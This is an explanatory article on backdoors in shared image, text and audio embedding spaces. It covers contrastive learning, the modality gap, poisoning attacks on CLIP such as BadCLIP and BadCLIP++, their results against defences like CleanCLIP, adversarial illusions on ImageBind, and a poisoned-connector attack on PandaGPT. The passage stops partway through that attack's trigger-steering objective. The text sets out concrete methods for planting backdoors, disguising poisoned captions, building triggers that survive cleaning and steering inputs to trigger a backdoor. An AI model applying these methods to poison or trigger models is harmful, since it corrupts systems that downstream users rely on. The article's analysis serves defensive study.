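# Backdoors that cross modalities in shared embedding spaces, and how disagreement checks and audits detect them

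## Shared embedding spaces, backdoors and three ways a backdoor can spread

A shared embedding space is a vector space into which several neural networks map different kinds of input, such as images, text and sound, so that inputs with related meanings are close together. A photograph of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of a bark then have similar vectors, and software built on the space can search, classify or generate whatever kind of input a vector came from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input contains a pattern an attacker chose. Researchers have studied backdoors since 2017 in image classifiers, which take only one kind of input. In a shared space, an attacker who plants a backdoor through images might also be able to trigger it or do damage through text or sound.

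A modality is a kind of input, and an encoder is a network that turns inputs of one modality into vectors. Few developers train encoders from scratch. *SceneBind* (2026) lists four published families as foundations for other multimodal systems: CLIP and SigLIP for images and text, CLAP for audio and text, and ImageBind for six modalities. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's commercial Gemini Embedding 2 as one space for text, images, video, audio and documents. A flaw in a popular encoder can therefore reach many products.

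### How contrastive learning builds the space

An encoder's output is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which fixes a direction in a space of that many dimensions. The usual measure of closeness between two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u\cdot v$ is the dot product and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most systems rescale every embedding to length 1, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the cosine similarity equals the dot product.

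CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, set the pattern for later systems. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. A linear projection at the end of each encoder brings both outputs to the same number of dimensions. Training proceeds in batches. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ combinations of an image with a caption, of which $N$ are true and $N^2-N$ false. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each contained more than a billion false combinations. Training raises the cosine similarity of the true combinations and lowers that of the false ones, a procedure known as contrastive learning. For the direction from image to text, the quantity to minimise (the contrastive loss, often called InfoNCE) is

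$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the length-1 embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ that of its own caption, $y_j$ that of caption $j$ in the batch, and $\tau$ a positive number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption when it has to pick one caption from the batch for image $i$. If that probability is 1 the loss for that image is zero, and the loss grows as the probability falls. A second term does the same from text to image, and CLIP minimises the average of the two.

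The temperature controls how much small differences in similarity matter. CLIP learns it during training and ends at 1/100. At that value, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's gets roughly 150 times the weight. A caption can therefore get the most weight even when its similarity to the image is low, as long as the other captions' similarities are lower.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two common uses of the trained encoders. In zero-shot classification, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. An image then receives the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's own vector. The text vectors serve as the classifier, so no labelled images are needed. The second use discards the text encoder and trains a small classifier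 on the image encoder's vectors, using labelled examples of the task. Both uses depend on the image encoder, so a corrupted one can affect either.

### Binding sound, depth, heat and motion to images

Training on every combination of modalities would require data for each combination, and very little exists for pairs such as thermal images and sound. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by pairing each further modality only with images or video. It paired audio with AudioSet videos, depth maps and thermal images with ordinary photographs of the same scenes, and motion-sensor readings with video from head-mounted cameras. Each modality has its own encoder, except that images and video share one. The image and text encoders came pretrained from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and stayed frozen. Only the encoders for audio, depth, thermal and motion data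 were trained, using the contrastive loss above with the new modality in place of the captions. This drew the four new modalities towards a fixed arrangement of image and text embeddings.

As a result, ImageBind also aligned modalities that were never paired in training. The embeddings of barks and of the word "dog" both lie near those of dog pictures, so they also lie near each other. Girdhar and colleagues call this emergent alignment and tested it by classifying sounds with text prompts. On ESC, a benchmark with 50 classes of sound, ImageBind was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 2.75% for random guessing and 68.6% for AudioCLIP, which was trained on pairs of audio and text.

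Other tests show a weaker link. In the comparison that *Fusion Embedding* reports, ImageBind's retrieval scores (one for each direction of search) are 0.404 and 0.348 between audio and text, which it did not train on as a pair, and 0.718 and 0.720 between audio and images, which it did. *MatBind* (2026), which applies the same scheme to measurements of materials, found that most modalities that were never paired in training matched about as well as paired ones. The exception was electronic structure and X-ray diffraction, which describe quite different physical properties. How well two unpaired modalities align seems to depend on how much information they share, so a result for audio and text may not carry over to thermal images and motion data. *EBind* (2025) notes that LanguageBind and UNITE use language instead of images as the anchor.

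### The modality gap

Alignment does not mix the modalities together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 image–caption pairs with CLIP and subtracted the average caption vector from the average image vector:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

The length of this difference was 0.82, on a sphere where points can be at most 2 apart. Images occupy one region of the sphere and captions another, and the distance between them is called the modality gap.

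Each region is also narrow. In CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two arbitrary images and 0.51 between two arbitrary captions. If those averages and the 0.82 describe the same version of CLIP, the average similarity between an image and a random caption works out to about 0.15. Two unrelated photographs would then usually lie much closer together than a photograph and a random caption.

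Liang and colleagues trace the gap between image and text vectors to two causes. An untrained network already squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random starting weights produce different cones. Contrastive learning then keeps the cones apart. When they shifted CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the loss rose; at CLIP's temperature, it was lowest at a distance of 0.82. They also almost removed the gap in one model before training it. Training widened that gap from 0.04 to 0.75, while the gap in a model with an ordinary start went from 1.19 to 1.30.

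Later work accepts that the modality gap exists but disputes its causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training and an imbalance of information between images and captions. It also cites experiments in which narrowing the gap after training made performance worse. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as frequent and pronounced in CLIP-like models.

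The gap between modalities makes accidental crossings unlikely, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can compute gradients through the encoder. If poisoned training images give a harmful meaning to one small region of the space, that region will probably lie among the image vectors, where ordinary sounds and sentences do not fall. Deliberately altered inputs, however, can cross the gap. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) computed small changes to images and sounds that moved their embeddings towards an arbitrary target from another modality. The altered inputs ended up closer to the target than any natural match, and they fooled zero-shot classification on ImageBind and AudioCLIP more than 99% of the time, even though neither encoder contained a backdoor.

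### Backdoors and the ways in

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Their running example is a street sign detector that works normally, except that it reads a stop sign with a particular sticker, the trigger, as a speed limit sign. This can be pictured as two parallel networks, one that performs the intended task and one that detects the sticker and overrides the first. The attacker has to fit both into the weights of a single network. The attacker must also preserve accuracy on clean inputs, because the user will check it before accepting the model. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) similarly defines a backdoored model, for systems that combine images and language, as one that stays close to the clean model on every input without the trigger and behaves as the attacker chose on inputs with it.

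The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. It means little without the model's accuracy on clean inputs and the rate at which the chosen output appears without a trigger. In a ten-class task with balanced classes, that rate is about 10% even for a perfect classifier.

Two related kinds of attack differ from backdoors. An adversarial example, such as the altered images of Zhang and colleagues, exploits a model that nobody has tampered with. Targeted poisoning corrupts training so that the model gets a few particular inputs wrong, such as one specific photograph. A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because someone has to plant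 the trigger and later present it.

NIST also separates data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters. These are the two ways to plant a backdoor in a shared embedding space.

Encoders like CLIP are vulnerable to data poisoning because their training data comes from the open internet and no one reviews the individual image-caption pairs. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found that false captions on 0.01% of the training pairs could be enough to plant a backdoor. However, an attacker who only poisons the data can't control how training brings a triggered image and its false caption together. Training may move the image's vector, the caption's vector or both, so an attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder may corrupt the text encoder instead.

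The other way to insert a backdoor is to tamper with a component or a checkpoint, the file in which a developer publishes a model's weights. Jia and colleagues consider two attackers: a provider who backdoors its own encoder before sharing it, and a third party who modifies a clean encoder and republishes it. *TrojanMaxxing* mentions attacks that modify only the vision encoder or only the connector, the small network that maps an encoder's outputs into the input space of a language model. An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint can choose which component to corrupt and measure the attack success rate before releasing it, but the victim has to download that particular file.

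### Three things called spreading

Writers on the subject say that backdoors "transfer" or "propagate" through a shared space, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In one sense, a backdoor crosses modalities when a trigger in one modality changes results that the user reads through another. Carlini and Terzis put a small patch on images, and zero-shot classification then matched those images to the wrong sentences. The poisoned image encoder moves every patched image towards the text vectors of the target class. Only the effect crosses modalities, since the trigger and the corruption are both on the image side and the text encoder can be entirely sound. This follows almost directly from the design, because a zero-shot classifier compares an image vector with text vectors. Searching a collection of images with a text query makes the same comparison.

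A stronger claim is cross-modal activation, in which an attacker plants the backdoor using data of one modality and triggers it through another that the poisoning never touched. This is useful to the attacker because a deployed service may accept images but not the audio used for the poisoning. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, achieved it by poisoning a connector. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, planted a backdoor in text and triggered it with an altered image, without changing the vision encoder. In both attacks, the attacker has to compute the triggering input in the second modality with access to the weights of the encoders involved, and an ordinary photograph or recording would not work. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap. The attacks therefore resemble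 adversarial examples aimed at a target the attacker has planted, and part of their success may come from the optimized input alone rather than the backdoor.

The last sense is inheritance, in which systems built on a reused encoder take over its flaw. In *BadEncoder*, Jia and colleagues adjust a clean image encoder so that any image with the trigger gets nearly the same vector as a reference picture of the target class, such as a stop sign, while clean images keep their original vectors. A customer later trains a classifier on the encoder's outputs, using clean data and a sound training procedure. The classifier learns to label that part of the space "stop sign", so it gives triggered images the same label. The attack success rate was 99% with an encoder pre-trained on small everyday photographs and a classifier for traffic signs. Inheritance does not require a second modality. Gu and colleagues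 had already seen a version of it in 2017, when they retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish ones and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Experiments since 2021 support the claims that image triggers can affect text-based results and that backdoors can be inherited. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) indicates that inheritance depends on what a developer reuses. A flaw in CLIP's image encoder carries over with that encoder, while a flaw in its text encoder shows up in text queries. The evidence for cross-modal activation comes from newer work with open models and well-informed attackers. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a survey by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), found no solid work on backdoors in contrastive models of sensor data, so most of the argument about depth, thermal and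 motion encoders like ImageBind's is still by analogy with images and text.

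## Poisoned image–caption pairs in CLIP

An attacker can poison CLIP's training data by posting images online that contain a small patch and pairing them with captions that don't match what the images show. For example, an attacker who wants zero-shot classification to label patched images as bananas could post photographs of dogs, kitchens and streets, all with the same patch and with captions that mention bananas.

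### How a false caption pulls on the encoders

The contrastive loss contains no test of whether a caption is true. It raises the similarity of whatever image and caption stand together in the dataset. A batch with only two captions is enough to show the effect. For one image, the loss then reduces to

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{(s_{\text{other}}-s_{\text{paired}})/\tau}\right)$$

where $s_{\text{paired}}$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the caption filed with it, $s_{\text{other}}$ is its similarity to the other caption, and $\tau$ is the temperature, here 0.1.

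In a clean pair, a photograph of a dog might have similarity 0.8 with its own caption and 0.2 with a caption about bananas. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-6})$, or about 0.0025, so training has almost nothing to correct. Suppose an attacker then adds the patch and pairs the photograph with the banana caption. Its similarity to that caption is 0.2, and its similarity to a true description of the dog, from another pair in the batch, is 0.6. The loss is now $\log(1+e^{4})$, or about 4.02, which is about 1,600 times as large.

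How hard a pair pulls on the encoders depends on the gradient of this loss. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors to length 1, training pushes the image vector $x$ in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=\frac{1-p}{\tau}\,\left(y_{\text{paired}}-y_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where the $y$ are the two caption vectors and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the paired caption. For the clean pair $p$ is about 0.998 and the factor in front is 0.025. For the poisoned pair $p$ is about 0.018 and the factor is 9.8. The poisoned pair therefore pulls about 400 times as hard, and it pulls away from the dog caption and towards the banana caption.

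A single pair like this would mostly teach the model about one photograph. The patch becomes a trigger because it is the only thing the poisoned images have in common. One poisoned pair moves a dog photo's embedding towards "banana" and another does the same for a kitchen photo, but the clean data contain many dogs and kitchens with correct captions, so moving dogs or kitchens in general would raise the loss on those pairs. Hardly any clean images contain the patch. If the image encoder learns to shift images with the patch towards "banana", the loss falls on all the poisoned pairs and barely changes on the clean ones.

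The pull weakens as the patched images move closer to the banana captions. Once those captions are clearly closer than all the others, $p$ nears 1 and training stops moving the images. The images can therefore stay in a part of the image region away from photographs of real bananas, across the modality gap from every caption, as long as "banana" is the nearest caption.

### How few pairs are enough

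Carlini and Terzis made the first measurements by training CLIP models from scratch on 3 million captioned images from the web. With 300 poisoned pairs, 0.01% of the data, the backdoor worked in zero-shot classification about 50% of the time. With only three poisoned pairs and no trigger, the model put one chosen photograph in the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000, with 40% probability. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no label, had required poisoning about a thousand times that share of the data.

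The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned pairs and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the backdoor's strength hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, it began to fade once the dataset had more than a million. OpenAI's training set for CLIP is over a hundred times larger than the largest dataset in this test, so the result may not hold there. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, while one with 30 million learned it in every run.

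For these comparisons, Carlini and Terzis measured how closely patched images cluster, because counting misclassified images would have meant training far more models. Two random images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in their model. After 0.01% poisoning, two images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78 regardless of what else was in them, so the patch largely overrides the scene in the embedding space.

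Carlini and Terzis paired the patched images with many different captions for the target class so that training would move the images' embeddings rather than the captions'. One change in how the image encoder treats the patch can fit all the pairs, while fitting them through the text encoder would require moving every caption's embedding. They also confirmed that an attacker can choose to corrupt the text encoder instead.

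### Which encoder changes more

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) studied both encoders in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. Their attack has no trigger, so it is targeted poisoning and not a backdoor in the strict sense. They fine-tuned a trained CLIP model on data that paired some captions about sheep with photographs of aeroplanes, so that searches for sheep would return aeroplanes, even with captions and photographs the model had never seen. With 125 false pairs, 0.08% of the data, an aeroplane appeared among the first ten results for 94% of the sheep captions, compared with 20% for randomly chosen captions.

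They then compared the poisoned model with one fine-tuned on clean data and measured how far each test embedding had moved. Image embeddings had moved further than text embeddings on both datasets. Each photograph in these datasets has several captions, which might have skewed the comparison, but the result was similar when they kept one caption per photograph.

That might suggest that the attack works mainly through the image encoder. To test this, Yang and colleagues repeated the attack with one encoder frozen, so that only the other could learn from the false pairs. The table gives their results for the sheep captions on the smaller dataset.

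| Encoders free to change | Aeroplane ranked first | Aeroplane in the first five | Average rank of the best-placed aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.0% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| Image encoder only | 20.0% | 85.6% | 3.0 |
| Text encoder only | 25.6% | 79.2% | 3.5 |
| Neither | 0.0% | 0.8% | 47.9 |

Changing either encoder alone can produce nearly the full effect of the attack. Which encoder looks more dangerous depends on the measure. Changing only the text encoder ranked an aeroplane first more often, but changing only the image encoder gave aeroplanes a better average rank. The larger dataset showed the same split. The distance an encoder's vectors move is therefore a poor indicator of how much the attack depends on that encoder.

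When the trigger is visual, the text encoder never receives the patch. It could contribute to the backdoor only by moving the banana captions to wherever the image encoder already puts patched images. If the image encoder had learned nothing about the patch, those images would be scattered among dogs, kitchens and streets. Varied captions also make it harder for the text encoder to contribute. Both reasons suggest that the backdoor is probably in the image encoder, but the only direct test is to replace one encoder at a time with a clean copy.

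### CleanCLIP

Yang and colleagues also found that their attack was easy to undo. After they fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean pairs for 50 steps, the share of sheep captions with an aeroplane in the first ten results fell from 94% to 3%. Clean data counter this attack directly because they pair sheep captions with pictures of sheep. A patch backdoor is harder to remove this way because clean data contain no patched images, so fine-tuning never trains the model to match a patched picture of a dog with a dog caption.

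CleanCLIP, which Hritik Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with this by realigning each modality separately. It also fine-tunes the suspect model on clean pairs, but it adds a contrastive loss among the images and another among the captions. For the images, the developer makes an altered copy of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to match each picture with its own copy:

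$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to I}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot \tilde{x}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot \tilde{x}_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the embedding of the altered copy of image $i$. The caption loss has the same form, but the copies are reworded or shortened captions.

The image loss doesn't use captions, so linking the patch to a caption does nothing to reduce it. The encoder can reduce it only by placing images according to their overall appearance and keeping different images apart. A backdoored encoder does the reverse with patched images, letting a small area determine the position of the whole image and drawing unrelated scenes together. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended effect as keeping triggered samples from forming an abnormal cluster. This effect must be indirect because the cleaning data contain no trigger. Retraining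 changes the features the encoder uses for all images, which also weakens its response to the patch.

CleanCLIP works fairly well against simple triggers. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) poisoned a CLIP model with a plain patch that succeeded 96% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs reduced this to 65%, and CleanCLIP, with the same amount of clean data, reduced it to 17%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about five percentage points, but an unpoisoned model lost about four under the same treatment, so most of the loss comes from the fine-tuning itself.

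### Matching the trigger to the target

Siyuan Liang (not the Liang who measured the modality gap) and colleagues designed BadCLIP to survive such cleaning. In older attacks the patch is arbitrary, such as a checkerboard, and training has to build the whole connection between it and the target. In BadCLIP, the attacker first takes a clean CLIP model, keeps its weights fixed, and adjusts the patch until images that carry it already lie close to the target, again "banana" in these experiments. The adjustment moves the images towards two kinds of embedding at once, hence the term "dual-embedding".

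On the text side, the patch should bring an image close to a range of natural captions about bananas. The poisoned pairs then start with a lower loss, so training changes the weights less. In the worked example, a patch that raised the similarity to the banana caption from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut the loss from 4.02 to 1.31. Smaller weight changes also leave fewer differences from a normal encoder for a detector to find.

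On the image side, the patch should move an image close to photographs of real bananas and away from its own unpatched version and other ordinary pictures. This is meant to help the backdoor survive clean fine-tuning. Any clean dataset good enough to preserve the model's accuracy will include correctly captioned bananas, and training on them keeps the banana region of the image space tied to the word "banana". If patched images lie in that region, fine-tuning also preserves their link to the word. CleanCLIP's image loss does not help much either, because the encoder now places a patched photo of a dog near bananas, just as it places bananas near each other.

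After cleaning with CleanCLIP, BadCLIP still succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 17% for the plain patch. Liang and colleagues found that the success rate after CleanCLIP was 74% with text matching alone, 65% with image matching alone, and 88% with both. Carefully selecting the images to poison raised it to 89.6%. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time when the cleaning used captions from a different source, which might have disturbed the match with the attacker's bananas.

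A second test shows what the image matching adds. Liang and colleagues discarded the text encoder and trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of clean, labelled photographs. The plain patch, which had worked well in zero-shot classification, now succeeded 0.2% of the time, while BadCLIP succeeded 99% of the time. Carlini and Terzis had already noticed that a backdoor can work in zero-shot classification and fail in this kind of classifier, but left the reason open. The modality gap may explain it. Zero-shot classification labels a poisoned image "banana" if that is the nearest caption, even when the image's vector is not among those of real banana photographs. A classifier trained on image vectors learns where those photographs lie, and BadCLIP puts its patched images there. If this explanation is right, many backdoors that cross from images to text would not work in systems that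 reuse only the image encoder.

It is unclear how much the poisoning itself contributes to these results. Liang and colleagues describe the ideal case as a patch that misleads the clean model without any change to its weights, which would be an adversarial example and require no backdoor. Their main results don't include the computed patch's success rate on an untouched CLIP, so a reader can't tell how much of the 99% the patch would have achieved without poisoning.

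### BadCLIP++

BadCLIP++, the 2026 successor to BadCLIP, is designed to make the poisoned pairs harder to notice and the backdoor harder to remove. The computed patch now looks like a QR code, which is unremarkable on a poster or a package. BadCLIP replaced the whole caption with one about bananas, which a filter can catch by comparing the caption with the picture. BadCLIP++ instead inserts a phrase about bananas into the original caption, so the text still partly describes the image.

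On its own, this disguise weakens the attack. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the success rate of the original BadCLIP fell from 98.8% to 63.2% when mixed captions were the only change, because a caption about both a dog and a banana lies further from the banana captions. Two further changes raised the rate to 98.9%. The patch now draws all patched images into one compact cluster near the centre of the banana photographs, and the attacker chooses captions to poison whose average, once the phrase is added, is close to the target.

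The headline figure of 99.99% comes from a version in which the attacker supplies the false data and also controls the training, as someone who publishes a finished model would. This attacker adds terms to the loss, including one that keeps each patched image close to its caption and another that keeps the weights near their original values. Without defences, controlling the training makes little difference, but after CleanCLIP the figure is 99.98% for this attacker and 81.1% for one who supplies only the data. The data-only figure is lower than the original BadCLIP's 89.6%, so disguising the captions makes the data-only attack less effective.

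The 0.3% poisoning rate means that 1,500 of the 500,000 pairs used to fine-tune OpenAI's already trained CLIP model were poisoned. Carlini and Terzis reached 50% in models trained from scratch, with one-fifth as many poisoned pairs and one-thirtieth the poisoning rate.

Liang and colleagues' detailed results do not support the claim in their abstract that the attack's success rate was above 99.90% under all nineteen defences they tested. Eleven of the defences are detectors, which flag suspicious data, models or inputs and so give no success rate to report. Two of the data filters among them caught more than half of the poisoned pairs. The other eight defences change how the model learns, during the poisoned training or afterwards.

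| Defence | What it does | BadCLIP success | BadCLIP++ success | Clean accuracy with BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.81% | 99.99% | 58.92% |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains on clean pairs | 92.50% | 99.99% | 54.12% |
| CleanCLIP | Adds losses within each modality | 89.60% | 99.98% | 54.45% |
| CleanerCLIP | Extends CleanCLIP with recombined examples | 1.61% | 96.32% | 53.22% |
| TSC | Retrains in two stages for consistent predictions | 96.57% | 99.99% | 55.51% |
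| ABL | Retrains after flagging the least similar pairs | 99.68% | 99.91% | 45.62% |
| UBT | Finds suspicious pairs and unlearns them | 0.02% | 98.67% | 57.20% |
| RoCLIP | Matches images with varying captions in training | 90.13% | 97.05% | 57.03% |
| SafeCLIP | Applies the image–caption loss only to pairs it rates safe | 0.12% | 0.37% | 15.21% |

SafeCLIP stops the attack almost completely, but its model is too inaccurate to be of much use. Even without poisoning, it reached only 21% accuracy in this setting, compared with 60% for the original CLIP. CleanerCLIP and UBT nearly eliminate the original BadCLIP with a tolerable loss of accuracy, so matching the trigger to both kinds of embedding does not by itself guarantee that a backdoor survives. BadCLIP++ gets past both defences in these tests, which used them unmodified. A defender who knew that the attack uses compact clusters and mixed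 captions might be able to adapt the defences.

The 2026 work also proposes a mathematical explanation of why clean fine-tuning fails. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works. After one step of clean training, its change obeys

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|\,\|g_{\text{clean}}\|\cos\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^{2}\,\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^{2}$$

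where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $\kappa$ limits how sharply the backdoor loss curves. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the step is small enough, the right-hand side is negative, and clean training then strengthens the backdoor a little instead of erasing it. Liang and colleagues prove that the angle is at most 90 degrees when the triggered images lie close enough to the real target images, relative to the distance between the target class and other classes.

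The measurements support a more modest conclusion: a backdoor seems to survive cleaning as long as clean training does not push against it. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.035 for BadCLIP++ and −0.001 for BadCLIP, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular in both attacks. BadCLIP still had an attack success rate of 89.6% after CleanCLIP, despite having no gradient alignment. The proof also covers only small steps near the poisoned weights, whereas an actual cleaning run takes thousands of steps and may leave that region.

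Poisoned data made for one model also worked on others. Liang and colleagues computed the patch and the captions with one version of CLIP and used the same pairs to poison four other image–text models, without the additional training losses. The attack's success rate was 98.7% on a CLIP model with a different type of image encoder and between 77% and 86% on three models from other families. An attacker who posts images online would therefore not need to know exactly which model a developer will train.

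For the physical tests, Liang and colleagues printed the triggers as stickers and put them on fruit, vegetables, dishes and packaging. They photographed the objects with ordinary phones from various angles and in changing light, with some of the stickers partly covered. BadCLIP++ succeeded in 65.03% of cases and a plain patch in 17.9%. The original BadCLIP, whose finely computed colours have to survive printing and photography, never succeeded.

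## A poisoned connector in PandaGPT, triggered through other modalities

The attackers in the CLIP experiments used images both to plant their backdoors and to trigger them. Cross-modal activation requires a backdoor to respond to a trigger in a modality that the attacker never poisoned. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested this on PandaGPT, an open chatbot that answers questions about images, sounds and other inputs. Their results need a baseline, because an attacker can often steer an input across modalities even in a model with no backdoor.

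### Adversarial illusions in clean encoders

Zhang and colleagues call their altered images and sounds adversarial illusions. The attacker takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a target $y$ in another modality, such as a sentence, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$1-\cos\left(E_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\,E_{\text{text}}(y)\right)$$

where $E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders. With the encoder's weights, the attacker can compute how a change in each pixel would affect the similarity, and then take many small steps in the direction that raises it. After each step, the attacker trims any pixel change that exceeds a fixed limit, so that the picture still looks the same to a person. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit allows each to change by at most 16.

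On ImageBind, photographs had an average similarity of 0.29 with their correct labels and 0.09 with randomly chosen targets. When Zhang and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 1, the similarity to the target rose to 0.57, and 93% of the altered images received the attacker's label. At a limit of 16, the similarity was 0.96 and every image received the attacker's label. The modality gap helps the attacker because even correctly matched images and text are far apart, so an altered image can easily be closer to its target text than a photograph is to its correct label. Sounds in ImageBind match their labels even more weakly, with an average similarity of 0.11, and altered sounds reached a similarity of 0.78 with their targets.

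The same method works on an untampered PandaGPT. Zhang and colleagues altered thermal images of street scenes to match the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what was in them. Another language model judged that about two-thirds of the answers described something unsafe, compared with none of the answers for the original images.

The attacker doesn't always need the target model's weights. Illusions computed on an OpenCLIP encoder of the type that ImageBind uses fooled ImageBind every time. Illusions computed on one type of encoder almost never worked on another, but those computed on two types at once did. Zhang and colleagues also fooled Amazon's commercial Titan embedding on 42% of images using only queries.

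Other modalities are at least as fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attacked three such encoders across six modalities. With very small changes to the input, UniBind, a relative of ImageBind, lost 95% of its accuracy on images, 89% on audio and all of it on point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners record. These attacks only had to cause an error of any kind, which is easier than causing a specific one.

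### Poisoning one connector

PandaGPT consists of ImageBind, a connector and a language model based on the open model Vicuna. ImageBind puts every modality into one space, so a single connector can pass all of them to the language model. PandaGPT's developers trained it only on images paired with text. It handles sounds through the shared space, though Zhang and colleagues noticed that it sometimes describes a sound as if it were a picture. If ordinary training on images carries over to sound, a backdoor planted through images might too.

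In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the attacker publishes a poisoned connector, and the victim combines it with the original encoder and language model. The attacker chooses one modality to poison and one seed sample from it, for example a single photograph. To the seed the attacker adds 49 altered copies, which may be cropped, flipped, recoloured or blurred, and 450 clean samples with correct captions. Training then changes only the connector, using a loss with three terms:

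$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda_{\text{feat}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}+\lambda_{\text{drift}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$$

The first term plants the backdoor. It is low when the language model gives a high probability to the desired answer, which is "This is a backdoor" for the seed and its copies, and the correct caption for clean samples.

The second term protects the model's normal behaviour. It compares the poisoned connector $C_{\text{poison}}$ with the original $C_{\text{clean}}$ on clean samples:

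$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{clean}}\left\|C_{\text{poison}}(E(x))-C_{\text{clean}}(E(x))\right\|^2$$

Without the second term, a connector that learned to map the seed to a new output might also shift its outputs for ordinary images and spoil their captions. The third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$, is the mean squared difference between the weights of the original and poisoned connectors, summed over the layers. It keeps the poisoned weights close to the originals, so that inspecting them reveals little. The two $\lambda$ factors set how much the second and third terms count.

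After training, the connector maps the seed and its altered copies to a small region of the language model's input space, and the model outputs the attacker's phrase when it receives vectors in that region. Wang and colleagues needed the copies because they could not get a stable target region from the seed alone, but going from 50 samples to 100 brought little improvement.

The language model stays frozen, so it responds to any given vector exactly as it did before the attack. Poisoning the connector can only move the seed to a place where the model already produces the phrase, and an input that reached the same place through a clean connector would get the same answer. In *Under the Skin*, by contrast, the backdoor is in the language model itself.

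### Steering other inputs towards the region

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker needs a single point to aim at. Wang and colleagues use the centre of the region, which they compute from the connector's outputs $z_1,\dots,z_N$ for the seed and its copies. They average the directions and the lengths of these vectors separately:

$$\bar u=\frac{\sum_j z_j/\|z_j\|}{\left\|\sum_j z_j/\|z_j\|\right\|},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\|z_j\|,\qquad c=\bar r\,\bar u$$

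The outputs point in similar directions but can differ in length, so the longest vectors would have the most influence on the direction of a plain average.

The attacker then takes an ordinary input from any modality and alters it, within a fixed limit, until the connector maps it close to $c$. The search minimises

$$-\alpha\cos(z,c)+\beta\,\|z-c\|^2$$

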